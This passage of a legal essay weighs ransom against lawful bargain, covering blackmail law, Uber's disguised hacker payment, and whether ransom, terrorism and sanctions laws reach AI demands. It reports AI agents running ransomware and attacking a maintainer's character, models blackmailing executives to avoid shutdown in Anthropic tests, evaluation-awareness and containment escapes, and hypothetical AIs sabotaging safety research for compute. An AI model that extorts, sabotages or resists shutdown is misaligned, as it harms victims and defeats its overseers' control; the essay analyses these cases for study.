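Entitlement does not fully explain the difference, because some blackmailers threaten only what they have a right to do. Suppose a man discovers that a married councillor is having an affair. He can lawfully tell her husband, and he can lawfully ask her for £5,000 towards a new roof. But if he threatens to tell her husband unless she pays, he is guilty of blackmail, which is a serious crime.

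Lawyers usually answer this question by quoting Lord Atkin in *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937): "What [one] has to justify is not the threat, but the demand" (quoted, by way of a later case, in Gatehouse Chambers' *The final word on lawful act duress*). The association protected car manufacturers' fixed prices. It could put a dealer who sold below the list price on a "stop list", which cut off his supplies, or let him pay a fine instead. The House of Lords held that demanding the fine was not necessarily blackmail, because the association had a genuine business reason for wanting dealers to obey its rules and the fine was an alternative to a step it could lawfully take. The judges added that an unreasonable sum might have changed the answer.

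Lord Atkin's remark identifies what a court should examine, but it doesn't explain why the councillor's blackmailer needs a justification for his demand when he needs none for revealing what he knows. Legal scholars have offered several explanations, but none covers every case.

James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people. If a blackmailer threatens to expose a wife's affair, for example, any grievance belongs to her husband, but the blackmailer uses it for his own gain. English law treats information about crimes similarly. Under section 5 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, it is an offence to accept money for keeping quiet about a serious crime, but a victim may accept reasonable compensation for the loss it caused. A shopkeeper may therefore agree not to report a thief who pays for what he stole, but a passer-by who saw the theft may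 not charge for silence, because he lost nothing. Lindgren's account applies less easily to embarrassing secrets that are nobody else's business, such as an old medical condition.

Nozick suggested another distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A buyer normally gains from a seller's existence, but a blackmailer's victim pays only to be as well off as if the blackmailer had never existed. This is true of ransoms too, but it is also true of many lawful settlements, since a company that pays to end a weak lawsuit would be better off if the claimant had never existed.

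The economist Ronald Coase argued that legal blackmail would be wasteful, because some people would spend their time uncovering secrets just to be paid not to reveal them. The argument resembles the case against paying ransoms, except that blackmail law punishes the person who receives the money. A few libertarians, including Walter Block, reject all of these explanations and think blackmail should be legal when the threatened act is lawful.

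Lindgren's explanation seems the most useful for separating ransoms from settlements, because it depends on whether the recipient has a claim to the payment. The chef wants wages he thinks he earned, while the councillor's blackmailer wants a roof, which has nothing to do with the affair.

It also matters who raises the subject of money. If the councillor offers £5,000 before the man asks for anything, the man has made no demand, so accepting the money is not blackmail. Public figures buy silence through confidentiality agreements, which are often lawful. But a demand can be implicit. A man who describes the affair in detail and then mentions the cost of a new roof may have made one.

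### A ransom recorded as a reward

Because the law treats ransoms and rewards differently, people sometimes call a ransom a reward. Uber, the ride-hailing company, did this in 2016 when it paid $100,000 to two hackers who had stolen its data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's security after a theft in 2014, when a hacker found a key to the company's cloud storage in code that an engineer had posted online. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, someone who had broken in by much the same method emailed him.

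The FTC says the attacker demanded a six-figure sum from Uber. The stolen files included 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 names with driving licence numbers. Uber paid through its "bug bounty" programme, which many companies have to reward outside researchers who find security flaws and report them responsibly.

The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints an order in which Sullivan's trial judge described how Uber fit the payment into its bug bounty program. Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan had asked, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Uber paid $100,000, although its usual maximum bounty was $10,000. The hackers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement promising that they "did not take or store any data", which everyone involved knew was false. Clark testified that when he pointed this out, Sullivan told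 him the wording would stay. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, then with their real names after Uber had identified them.

Nobody told the FTC. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the theft that November, a year after Uber had learned of it.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of two federal crimes. One was obstructing a proceeding before a government agency, under section 1505 of title 18 of the US Code, because he had kept the FTC from learning of the theft. The other was misprision of a felony, under section 4, which means knowing of a serious crime, concealing it and not reporting it. According to Fortune (2022), he was probably the first executive to face criminal charges over a theft of company data. He received three years'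 probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

Prosecutors did not charge Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, with paying the hackers. If Uber had told the FTC and the police what had happened and then paid the same $100,000, he would not have committed obstruction or misprision. Paying a ransom and keeping quiet is not enough for misprision, because the prosecution has to prove that the defendant actively concealed the crime. Sullivan did that through the false agreement and the misleading account to Khosrowshahi.

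The federal appeals court for the western states upheld both convictions on 13 March 2025, in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). Federal law makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Sullivan's most interesting argument was that Uber had authorised the hackers' access after the fact by agreeing to bring them into its bounty programme. If so, they had committed no felony for him to conceal.

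Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for all three judges, rejected this. She reasoned that a hacker needs permission at the moment of access, and these hackers had none. She warned that allowing companies to grant permission afterwards would encourage extortion, because hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the victim rewrite its bounty terms to make the theft legal. It could also hurt honest researchers, since a company could presumably withdraw permission afterwards too. The court did not decide whether a bounty programme can authorise researchers in advance.

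Sullivan also argued that the trial judge should have told the jury that, to convict him of obstruction, it had to find a connection between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The court held that the standard instructions already implied this. He also said that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not resolve that point, because Uber had such a duty and the jury could not have convicted him without finding that he had caused Uber to breach it. Finally, he objected to the jury seeing one hacker's guilty plea, but the court found nothing wrong with that. The court issued a slightly amended opinion in November 2025, and the US Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that on 29 June 2026 the justices declined to hear the case.

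Uber learned something about its security from the hackers, so perhaps a small part of the money could have been a fair reward. But a researcher in a genuine bounty programme accepts terms the company set beforehand and does not hold its customers' data while discussing the price. Uber's security chief later conceded this at a Senate hearing, according to SecurityWeek, and the company added the instruction "Don't extort us" to its bounty page.

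### Five tests

A court would not apply these as a checklist, and the first two matter most. Together they should identify most ransoms, whatever the parties call them.

1. **Entitlement.** Was the recipient legally free to do what the payment prevents? A claimant may sue, but a hacker may not publish stolen files. Where the threatened act is lawful, as in much blackmail, the recipient also needs a good reason to be asking for money. (This test is hardest to apply to a recipient whose rights the law has never defined, such as an AI system.)
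2. **Source of the harm.** Did the recipient create the danger, or wrongfully put the payer in a weak position? Ting did, while the airline mostly took advantage of a weakness that already existed.
3. **Who proposed the payment.** An unprompted offer from the payer points away from extortion, provided that the recipient had not hinted at what would happen without it.
4. **What the payer gets in return.** Information, work or the end of a genuine legal claim suggests a bargain. A promise to stop doing wrong suggests a ransom.
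5. **Openness.** Could both sides describe the payment accurately to a court or regulator? Many lawful settlements are confidential, so secrecy proves little, but a false description like Uber's is strong evidence that the parties knew they had something to hide.

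## Would these laws apply if an AI made the demand?

When a person or organisation uses an AI to demand a ransom, the usual laws apply because the money goes to someone those laws recognise. They are much harder to apply when the AI acts for nobody. The main British offence of funding terrorism, as worded, could still cover the payer, but the American material-support offence could not. Sanctions would matter only if someone on a sanctions list ended up with the money. No court appears to have ruled on a ransom paid to an AI, so the answers for an AI acting alone are based on the wording of statutes that legislators wrote with people in mind.

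### What AI agents have already done

In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into an organisation's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. Clark (2026) describes the attack for the security company Sysdig in *JADEPUFFER*, which is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Sysdig called it the first documented case in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ran a ransomware attack from start to finish.

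Paying would not have helped the victim, because nobody could have unlocked the records. The agent generated a random decryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. The money might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, and the model may have copied it from its training data. But the address belongs to a live wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin and whose owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled this wallet or whether a ransom would have gone to a stranger.

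Reports differ on how far a person directed the attack. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described it as having no human in charge. Clark had good evidence that the agent worked by itself once it had started. For example, it diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds, and its code was full of explanatory comments, which language models write by habit and human attackers rarely include. But he also said, in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. The agent used an administrator's login details that it had not found on the victim's systems, so a person had probably stolen them earlier. The agent seems to have done nearly all the technical work, but a person decided to commit the crime, and that decision matters more legally.

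An incident in February 2026 is harder to attribute to a person. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Shambaugh shows in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which suggests that no person was typing.

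The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. After people complained, the operator told the agent only that "you should act more professional", and left it running for six days. Its personality instructions included "Don't stand down". On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He explained these estimates, but nobody can check the operator's story.

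Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The post probably would not be blackmail in England even if a person had written it. The agent attacked him without first threatening to do so, and it wanted him to accept free code rather than hand over money or other property.

Researchers have seen clearer blackmail in simulations. In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email account. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers also resorted to blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

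Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. In one training experiment, showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind that behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

Newer models may also behave well because they recognise the test. Anthropic's safety report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency. The company also accepts that its methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

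Nobody has yet documented a ransom demand from an AI acting for itself outside a simulation. But models have attacked real organisations without being told to. Anthropic found that Claude escaped containment three times during cybersecurity tests and targeted other organisations, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*.

### An AI is not a person in law

English and American statutes use "person" for human beings and bodies that people form, such as companies. Britain's Interpretation Act 1978 defines it to include "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate". The American equivalent, the Dictionary Act, lists corporations, partnerships and associations alongside individuals. An AI system is not a human being or a group of human beings.

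Patent cases support this reading. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system called DABUS could not be an inventor because the Patents Act requires an inventor to be a natural person, meaning a human being. A US appeals court reached the same result in 2022. These decisions do not settle what "person" means in every other statute, but no comparable authority supports the opposite reading. Utah and Idaho have also passed laws against treating an AI as a legal person.

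An AI cannot commit blackmail, because section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* applies only to "a person", but someone who uses an AI to extort money can. English law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent agent, meaning someone who cannot be blamed for their part. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old child found it and gave it to the baby. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. A court should find it even easier to convict someone who acted through a machine, because the machine could not be prosecuted instead.

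If the AI in the hospital case has escaped from someone who meant no harm, nobody has committed blackmail. That person might still be liable for negligence or a computer offence, depending on what they knew the AI might do.

None of this decides whether the hospital may pay. The laws on paying depend on who will get the money, what that recipient may do with it, or who the payer is. The table shows how they would apply to the payer in three situations:

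| Law | A criminal with no terrorist links is behind the AI | A listed terrorist group uses the AI | The AI acts for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorist financing, section 15(3) | No, unless the payer has reasonable cause to suspect a terrorist use | Yes, if the payer has reasonable cause to suspect a terrorist use | Possibly |
| American material support, section 2339B | No | Yes, if the payer knows enough about the group | No |
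| British and American sanctions | Only if the criminal is on a sanctions list | Yes, if the group is also on the sanctions list, even if the payer has no idea | Only if someone on a list gets the money |
| Florida's ban on payments by public bodies | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The answers for criminals and terrorist groups that use an AI rest on settled law, but those for an AI acting on no one's behalf are only interpretations of the laws' wording.

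### When someone is behind the AI

The operator of JADEPUFFER was in much the same legal position as a gang that sends its demands by email. Paying the operator breaches sanctions if they are on a sanctions list, but a private company may legally pay an ordinary criminal.

An AI does make it harder to tell which of these is true. When a model writes the ransom note and negotiates, the clues specialists usually look for may reveal more about the model than about its operator. Clark found that the contact address in the JADEPUFFER note appeared in no database of known threats and that the note's format matched no known campaign, so a victim that made every recommended check would have learned almost nothing.

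The AI's operator may also have tried to stay hidden. According to The Shamblog, the person who ran MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh found no way to trace the agent to its operator, and called for rules that would make such tracing possible.

If the JADEPUFFER model did invent its payment address, the ransom would have gone to someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Sanctions law would still apply to that payment. A victim could follow the instructions of a criminal who isn't on a sanctions list and still breach sanctions because the wallet belonged to someone who is.

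### When a terrorist group uses the AI

Suppose a proscribed organisation runs the agent that has locked the hospital's records. In Britain, the hospital commits an offence under section 15(3) if it pays when it has reasonable cause to suspect the connection, whether a person or a program collects the money.

The same group could more easily protect an American payer from the material-support offence, perhaps without meaning to. An American hospital commits this offence only if it knows it is paying a terrorist group, and a group that cared only about money could tell its agent never to mention it. The hospital would still risk a civil penalty under sanctions law.

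An agent might also name a terrorist group that has nothing to do with the attack. JADEPUFFER's agent wrote that it had backed up the victim's data to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had. A model could also make up a terrorist affiliation, even if its operator never told it to lie. Such a claim would still give a British hospital reason to suspect terrorism. The hospital would need other evidence to safely discount the claim, beyond the fact that language models often get things wrong.

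### Can an AI commit terrorism?

Now suppose the agent really acts on nobody's behalf. It holds the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet, and it will unlock the patient records only if the hospital pays £500,000 and Parliament grants legal rights to AI systems.

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* defines terrorism as "the use or threat of action" of certain kinds, without specifying who must act. One hint that Parliament had people in mind is that action endangering life must endanger a life "other than that of the person committing the action". The descriptions of the other kinds, such as creating a serious risk to public health or disrupting an electronic system, don't mention a person committing the action. Locking a hospital's records could fit either of these two descriptions, whether a person or an AI did it.

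The agent is also trying to influence the government, and it seems to have a cause. A demand for AI legal rights would pass Hall and Cassam's tests because it rests on an ideal that others can share, and some people already campaign for such rights. An agent that wanted only enough money to keep itself running would have no more of a cause than the Somali pirates did.

The action must be "designed" to influence a government or intimidate the public, and it must be taken "for the purpose of" advancing the cause. These words are difficult to apply to an AI. Courts normally treat purpose as a state of mind, and no court has decided whether software has one.

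A prosecutor could argue that an agent's purpose is the goal its plans and actions show it working towards. Agents often write out their reasons as they work, so there might be plenty of evidence of this. Parliament also wanted to keep money away from political violence, which harms a hospital's patients just as much when a program organises it. The defence would reply that only a person can have a purpose in the legal sense, and that courts should not stretch a criminal statute to cover something Parliament never considered. The prosecutor's reading fits the definition better, because section 1 describes actions rather than actors. But judges usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which helps the defence.

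The hospital could be guilty even if the defence is right that software cannot have a purpose. Section 15(3) concerns how the money may be used, and the agent may use it to pay people, who can have a purpose. If the agent offers to pay anyone who will firebomb a data centre for the cause, the hospital has reason to suspect that people will use the ransom for terrorism.

### Can an AI receive money?

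Section 15(3) covers anyone who "provides" money and does not mention a recipient. Making money available counts as providing it, so a payer who transfers bitcoin to a wallet that only an AI can open has provided money. It would be strange if the payer could escape liability because nobody owned the wallet.

Section 17, which covers negotiators, is different because it applies to an arrangement that makes money available "to another", and in a statute "another" normally means another person. On that reading, a negotiator who agrees a price with an AI acting for nobody has not committed this offence. But a negotiator who knowingly helps the hospital to commit the section 15(3) offence could be guilty as an accessory. Section 17 may also apply if a person handles the money at some point, as will happen in many cases. That person could be the owner of a cryptocurrency exchange or of the servers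 that the AI wants to rent.

An AI may demand something other than money. In the sabotage case, the model demands computing power from its developer, which would keep ownership of the chips and let the model use them. British law could still treat this as providing property, because lending is enough. The American definition of material support is broader and also covers services. But the developer would commit an offence in either country only if providing the computing power met the other requirements, and a model that demands computing power for its own projects has no obvious link to terrorism.

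Money-laundering law may also have a gap. If an AI extorts £500,000 and no person has committed an offence, the money may not be criminal property under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. A company that knew where the money came from could then sell the AI a year's use of its servers without committing money laundering. A court would probably try hard to avoid this result, for example by finding that whoever released the AI had committed an offence.

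### Why material support does not fit

The American offence leaves much less room for argument, because it covers only payments to a foreign organisation that the State Department has designated. The statute that authorises those designations lists what counts as an organisation, including companies, associations, funds and groups of persons, and a single AI system is none of these. The chapter of the US Code that contains the offence, section 2339B, also defines a "person" as an individual or entity "capable of holding a legal or beneficial interest in property", which an AI is not.

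An American hospital that paid an AI acting for nobody would therefore not violate section 2339B, even if it knew that the AI planned further attacks. If people formed a foreign group to support the AI, the State Department could designate that group, and a payment to the AI might then be a payment to the group. Britain's power to proscribe organisations has a similar limit, since the *Terrorism Act 2000* describes an organisation as including "any association or combination of persons".

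### Can a government put software on a sanctions list?

The US Treasury tried this in August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency together so that nobody can trace where it came from. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group had stolen.

Tornado Cash runs on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out cryptocurrency transactions automatically. Its developers made some of them immutable, so nobody could change, remove or disable them. The Treasury added these programs' addresses to its sanctions list as the property of an entity called Tornado Cash. Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash was not a person that the Treasury could sanction and that the programs were not property.

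They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett held for the court that the immutable programs were not property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court also found the programs were not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and there was only code on the other side, or services, because a service requires "human effort".

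The Treasury had argued that the sanctions were needed to stop money laundering. The court did not doubt that the aim was legitimate, but thought that any gap in the statute was for Congress to fill. Money Laundering Watch's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) quotes the court's suggestion that Congress might update a law "enacted during the Carter Administration" to cover modern technology. In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list but left one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on it.

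A typical AI model is easier to own than the Tornado Cash programs. It consists of files, and whoever holds them can usually change them, delete them or keep other people out. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the decision would probably not protect a network whose operators still have some control over it. The same reasoning should apply to a model that its developer can shut down. A model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers, and that nobody could delete, would be more like Tornado Cash.

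Even if a model is property, the Treasury can block it under the emergency powers statute only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in it. If an American company's model escaped and began demanding money for itself, there might be no such interest.

The Treasury could instead try to list the AI as a person. Its regulations cover individuals and entities, and give partnerships, corporations, groups and other organisations as examples of entities. As Levin and colleagues point out, the appeal court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity. There was at least an argument that it was, because people had founded it and others had a say in running it. That argument would be much weaker for an AI with nobody behind it. These are inferences from a case about simple, unchanging code, and another court might take a different view of an agent that can plan, bargain and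 spend money. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Britain has no equivalent case. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers designate "persons", which includes organisations and any association or combination of persons. Ministers could designate the people who build or run an AI, but the AI itself does not easily fit that definition.

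The authorities might avoid this problem if the AI used a company. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that gaps in state company law would allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. If he is right, an AI could hold a bank account through such a company, and a government could put the company on its sanctions list like any other.

### Bans that depend on the payer

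A ban on paying is easier to apply to an AI's demand if the ban depends on who pays. Florida's law refers to "a ransom demand", which in ordinary English includes a note that a program wrote for its own purposes. A county treasurer there would not need to know who or what wrote the note to tell whether the ban applied.

North Carolina's law fits an AI's demand less well because it forbids dealings with "an entity" that has encrypted a public body's data. A prosecutor or auditor would have to argue that an AI acting for nobody is an entity, a question the Tornado Cash court left open. The argument is stronger here than in sanctions law, because North Carolina's legislators wanted to keep public money from attackers of every kind and had no list of named persons to maintain.

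The planned British ban on ransom payments would cover hospitals and, depending on its wording, could make it illegal for them to pay an AI as well as a person. If the National Security Bill describes ransomware as something that a "person" or "criminal" does, a hospital could argue that the ban does not apply to an AI acting alone.

Until the ban becomes law, the hospital has to decide without knowing whether a person is behind the demand. The negotiator thinks that an AI is running the operation, but an AI also ran the JADEPUFFER operation, and there was a person behind that one. The hospital should therefore assume that a person will probably get the money, and make the usual checks. If nothing suggests terrorism, paying would probably not be a crime, although it would carry the usual sanctions risk. Before paying, the hospital should also ask the agent to unlock a few sample records.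 An agent that had discarded its key, as JADEPUFFER's did, could not do this.

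## Which payments to an AI would be ransom, and which a lawful bargain?

A developer that paid a ransom to its own AI model would probably commit no crime, because paying a ransom is usually legal. It would still need to know whether a payment was a ransom, because a ban on ransoms would have to allow ordinary bargains, and because recording a ransom as wages would disguise it, as Uber did when it paid hackers through its bug bounty program. Ransoms and bargains are hard to distinguish under the two most detailed proposals for paying AI systems, because each would pay for useful work and good behaviour together.

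### A foundation and a wage

Redwood Research designed its proposal for early AI systems, meaning those with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control over the future. The developer would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for one AI, which would decide with the trustees how to spend it. They might buy computing time for the AI to work out what it values, give the money to a cause it favours, or invest it. The trustees would refuse to do anything illegal or dangerous to people. They could release some of the money once the developer had checked part of the AI's conduct, but they would hold the rest until there were better tools, which might show from old records whether the AI had secretly sabotaged its work.

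A model normally keeps no memory between conversations, so it might agree to a deal in one and have no record of it in the next. Redwood prefers to solve this by training the model on documents that describe the deal.

In law, the deal would be between the developer and the foundation. English courts enforce a conditional promise to give money if it is in a deed, and the condition could be how a piece of software behaves. Holding the money on trust for the AI would be harder, because English law generally requires a private trust to have a beneficiary who can go to court. Redwood accepts that binding the trustees might be difficult, and suggests choosing people who care about the job. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, expects an AI's confidence in a deal to depend more on whether particular people keep their promises than on any legal mechanism.

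*Risk-Averse AIs* instead proposes that the developer pay every running copy of the model a small regular wage, which the copy would lose if it rebelled. This works cheaply only if the model is risk-averse about money, so that it would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers would have to train their models to prefer this.

### What would it cost to outbid a rebellion?

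The paper works out the price with a utility function, which gives a number for how much the AI values each level of wealth. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of

*u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)*.

The first $100 takes this AI's utility from 0 to about 0.63, and the next $100 takes it only to 0.86. No amount of money takes it above 1.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it enormous wealth, with a utility of almost exactly 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that the developer will really pay the promised sum, *x*, and a 49% chance of getting nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

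*0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5*.

Dividing both sides by 0.51 and rearranging gives

*e^(−0.01x) < 1/51*, so *x > ln(51)/0.01*, or about $393.

That is the total value today of all the future payments. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of roughly ten cents a day is enough.

The answer depends heavily on the two probabilities. The same method gives these minimum payments:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance that the developer pays | Minimum payment |
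|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 50% or less | No amount is enough |

A developer that breaks its promises can't make up for it by promising more. An AI strong enough to be sure of winning would also turn down any offer.

Without risk aversion, the price becomes absurdly high. An AI that valued every dollar equally and faced the odds in the table's top row would want about 98% of everything it could seize. Many prices fall between these extremes. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the minimum would be about $3.93 million, or around $1,000 a day. A developer could afford that if the AI's work was worth more.

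The training is the weak point, because developers can teach a model to be cautious with bets of a few hundred dollars but can't safely offer it a real chance to seize power and see what it does. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous hypothetical stakes.

### Is that a wage or protection money?

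*Risk-Averse AIs* describes the money both as payment for service and as a way to "pay these AIs not to rebel against us". Whether the payment would be a ransom or a lawful bargain may depend on which description is accurate.

Banks pay their cashiers partly to give them something to lose if they steal. Nobody calls this pay a ransom, because the cashiers work for it and haven't threatened to steal. If a cashier asked for an extra $50 a week not to rob the till, the $50 would be protection money, even if the bank paid it as wages. The proposed AI wage is mostly like the cashiers' ordinary pay, because the developer offers it without the AI demanding it, pays every copy whether or not it has bad goals, and gets work in return.

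The way the paper calculates the minimum payment makes it look more like ransom, because the minimum depends on how likely the AI is to win a rebellion and not on the value of its work. In the table, an AI that becomes better at rebelling can command $393 instead of $22 for the same job. The paper recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly because AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and a wage set for that reason would have less to do with the danger. But it also compares the developer to a dictator who keeps his generals supplied with expensive wine. The generals already owe him their loyalty, and he gives them the wine because they command troops, which is closer to protection money.

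Paying an AI for a particular task is easier to classify. The paper describes an AI that would solve a safety problem for $1.99, even though the solution would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Part of the price compensates the AI for that reduced chance, but this doesn't make the payment a ransom, just as a burglar's pay for fitting locks is still a wage even if the job leaves him fewer opportunities to steal.

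Redwood's deal includes both kinds of payment. A developer can buy research ideas or evidence of misalignment from an AI as it would from a consultant. But the AI's side of the deal also includes "Stop sabotaging us" and not trying to take over the company. A person who took money for only those two promises would be taking a ransom.

Redwood also leans towards paying only AIs that really have been scheming and are able to help. It has a practical reason, since a model might otherwise invent a plot to get the reward. But a well-behaved model would then earn nothing, having no sabotage to stop, whereas under the wage proposal it would earn the same as any other. Money that goes only to wrongdoers, for ceasing to do wrong, is hard to call a wage. (Redwood does say that there may be ethical reasons to make deals with a wider range of AIs.)

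### The three cases

The tests that separate a ransom from a settlement were made for people and companies, but most of them can be applied to an AI without much strain:

| | Hospital case | Disclosure case | Sabotage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the AI free to do what the payment prevents? | No | Probably, since it had no duty to confess | Free to refuse work, perhaps, but not to deceive |
| Did the AI create the problem? | Yes | Partly, by hiding what it did | Yes, though the developer trained it |
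| Who proposed the payment? | The AI | The developer | The AI |
| What does the payer get? | Its own records | Information | An end to the sabotage |
| Could the payer describe the payment openly? | Yes, as a ransom | Yes, as a reward | Yes, but calling it a wage would mislead |
| Verdict | Ransom | Lawful bargain | Mostly ransom |

The hospital is paying a ransom whether the AI works for a gang or for nobody, because all it gets for its money is its own patient records, which it is already entitled to. The AI's legal status doesn't change this, though it matters a great deal to whether anyone has committed blackmail.

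In the disclosure case, the developer itself offers to pay for information that nobody was obliged to give it, though it might seem wrong to pay a model for a confession it should have made anyway. In the English case *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), a company paid two senior managers £50,000 to leave and then learned that they had secretly been trading on their own account. The House of Lords held that they had no duty to confess and could keep the money. Later cases have required company directors to disclose their own misconduct, but a model is not a director.

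Suppose the model has found a security hole in the developer's systems. If it describes the hole and collects an advertised reward, it is in the position of an honest researcher in a bounty programme. But if it threatens to use the hole, or to tell other models about it, unless the developer pays more, it is demanding a ransom.

### The sabotage case

Here the model asks for computing power, say 10,000 hours on the developer's chips, in return for no longer spoiling its safety research.

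A human researcher who asked for money to stop doing this would be threatening to keep breaching his contract, so the money would be a ransom. The model has no contract to breach and owes its work to nobody, so on a strict reading its demand resembles an unemployed person's refusal to work for free.

That reading conflates holding back effort with passing off the results as one's best work, and the model did both. Someone with no contract may decline to design a bridge, but he may not hand over a design he knows is faulty and watch the client build it, even if he drew it for free. The duty he would break protects people who rely on what others tell them, regardless of employment. The developer relied on the model's research in the same way.

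The model's bargaining power also comes from the deception. If the developer could tell good research from bad, it could discard the bad and give the work to another model, and the demand would amount to a resignation. But safety research is hard to check, as *Risk-Averse AIs* emphasises, because a plan for controlling an AI can look sound and still fail. The model is in much the same position as James Henry Ting, Akai's former chairman, who withheld information from the company's liquidators and then charged them for his cooperation.

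*Does it matter that the developer created the model?* The developer can say that it already owns the model, the chips and all the research, so it would be paying for its own property, just as the hospital would. This is legally correct, but it also means that the developer gives nothing to anyone else by letting the model use some chips. Its accountants would probably record the computing time as a running cost, like the cost of repairing a faulty machine. On that view, the computing time is neither a ransom nor a settlement, because no second party receives it.

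Unlike a faulty machine, the model can charge more when the factory is in a hurry. Courts today might well treat the two alike, but a ransom rule that ignored this difference would fail in its purpose, which is to discourage demands that exploit someone's urgent need.

The developer's role in creating the model also counts against the developer, because its training produced the goals the model is now pursuing. This doesn't excuse the model's deception, but it makes the developer look less like an innocent victim than the hospital does. The developer would look worse still if it had promised the model computing power for earlier work and then withheld it. The model's demand would then resemble a claim for unpaid wages, though no court would hear it, and a payment up to the promised amount would be closer to settling a debt.

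A payment can be a ransom even if the developer makes the first offer. Redwood suggests that developers regularly ask their models whether they want to make a deal. If the developer had asked all its models this, with a fixed reward for admitting to sabotage, and this model had come forward, that would be the disclosure case again. But if the developer had discovered the sabotage itself and offered computing power to end it, it would be paying a ransom, just as a family does when it phones the kidnappers with an offer before they have named a price.

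An AI's silence is also weaker evidence of good faith than a person's. Redwood points out that opening negotiations is riskier for the model than for the developer. Asking for a deal may reveal that the model is misaligned, and the developer keeps that information, while the model by default forgets the conversation. A model that waits for an offer may only be protecting itself.

The model made the demand and offers only to stop deceiving the developer, so the 10,000 hours are mostly a ransom. The developer could try to turn part of the payment into a bargain by asking for something it doesn't already have a right to, such as a list of the spoiled experiments with an explanation of each flaw, or new research that another model can check.

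Calling the payment a bargain may only give the ransom a better name. One test is to compare the payment with what someone else would need to provide the same thing. If other models could recheck the research in 500 hours of computing time, then 500 hours is a fair payment for the list, and the other 9,500 are still a ransom. Uber's payment to its hackers also fails this test, since it was ten times the company's usual maximum bounty.

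### Would legal rights give AIs something to sell?

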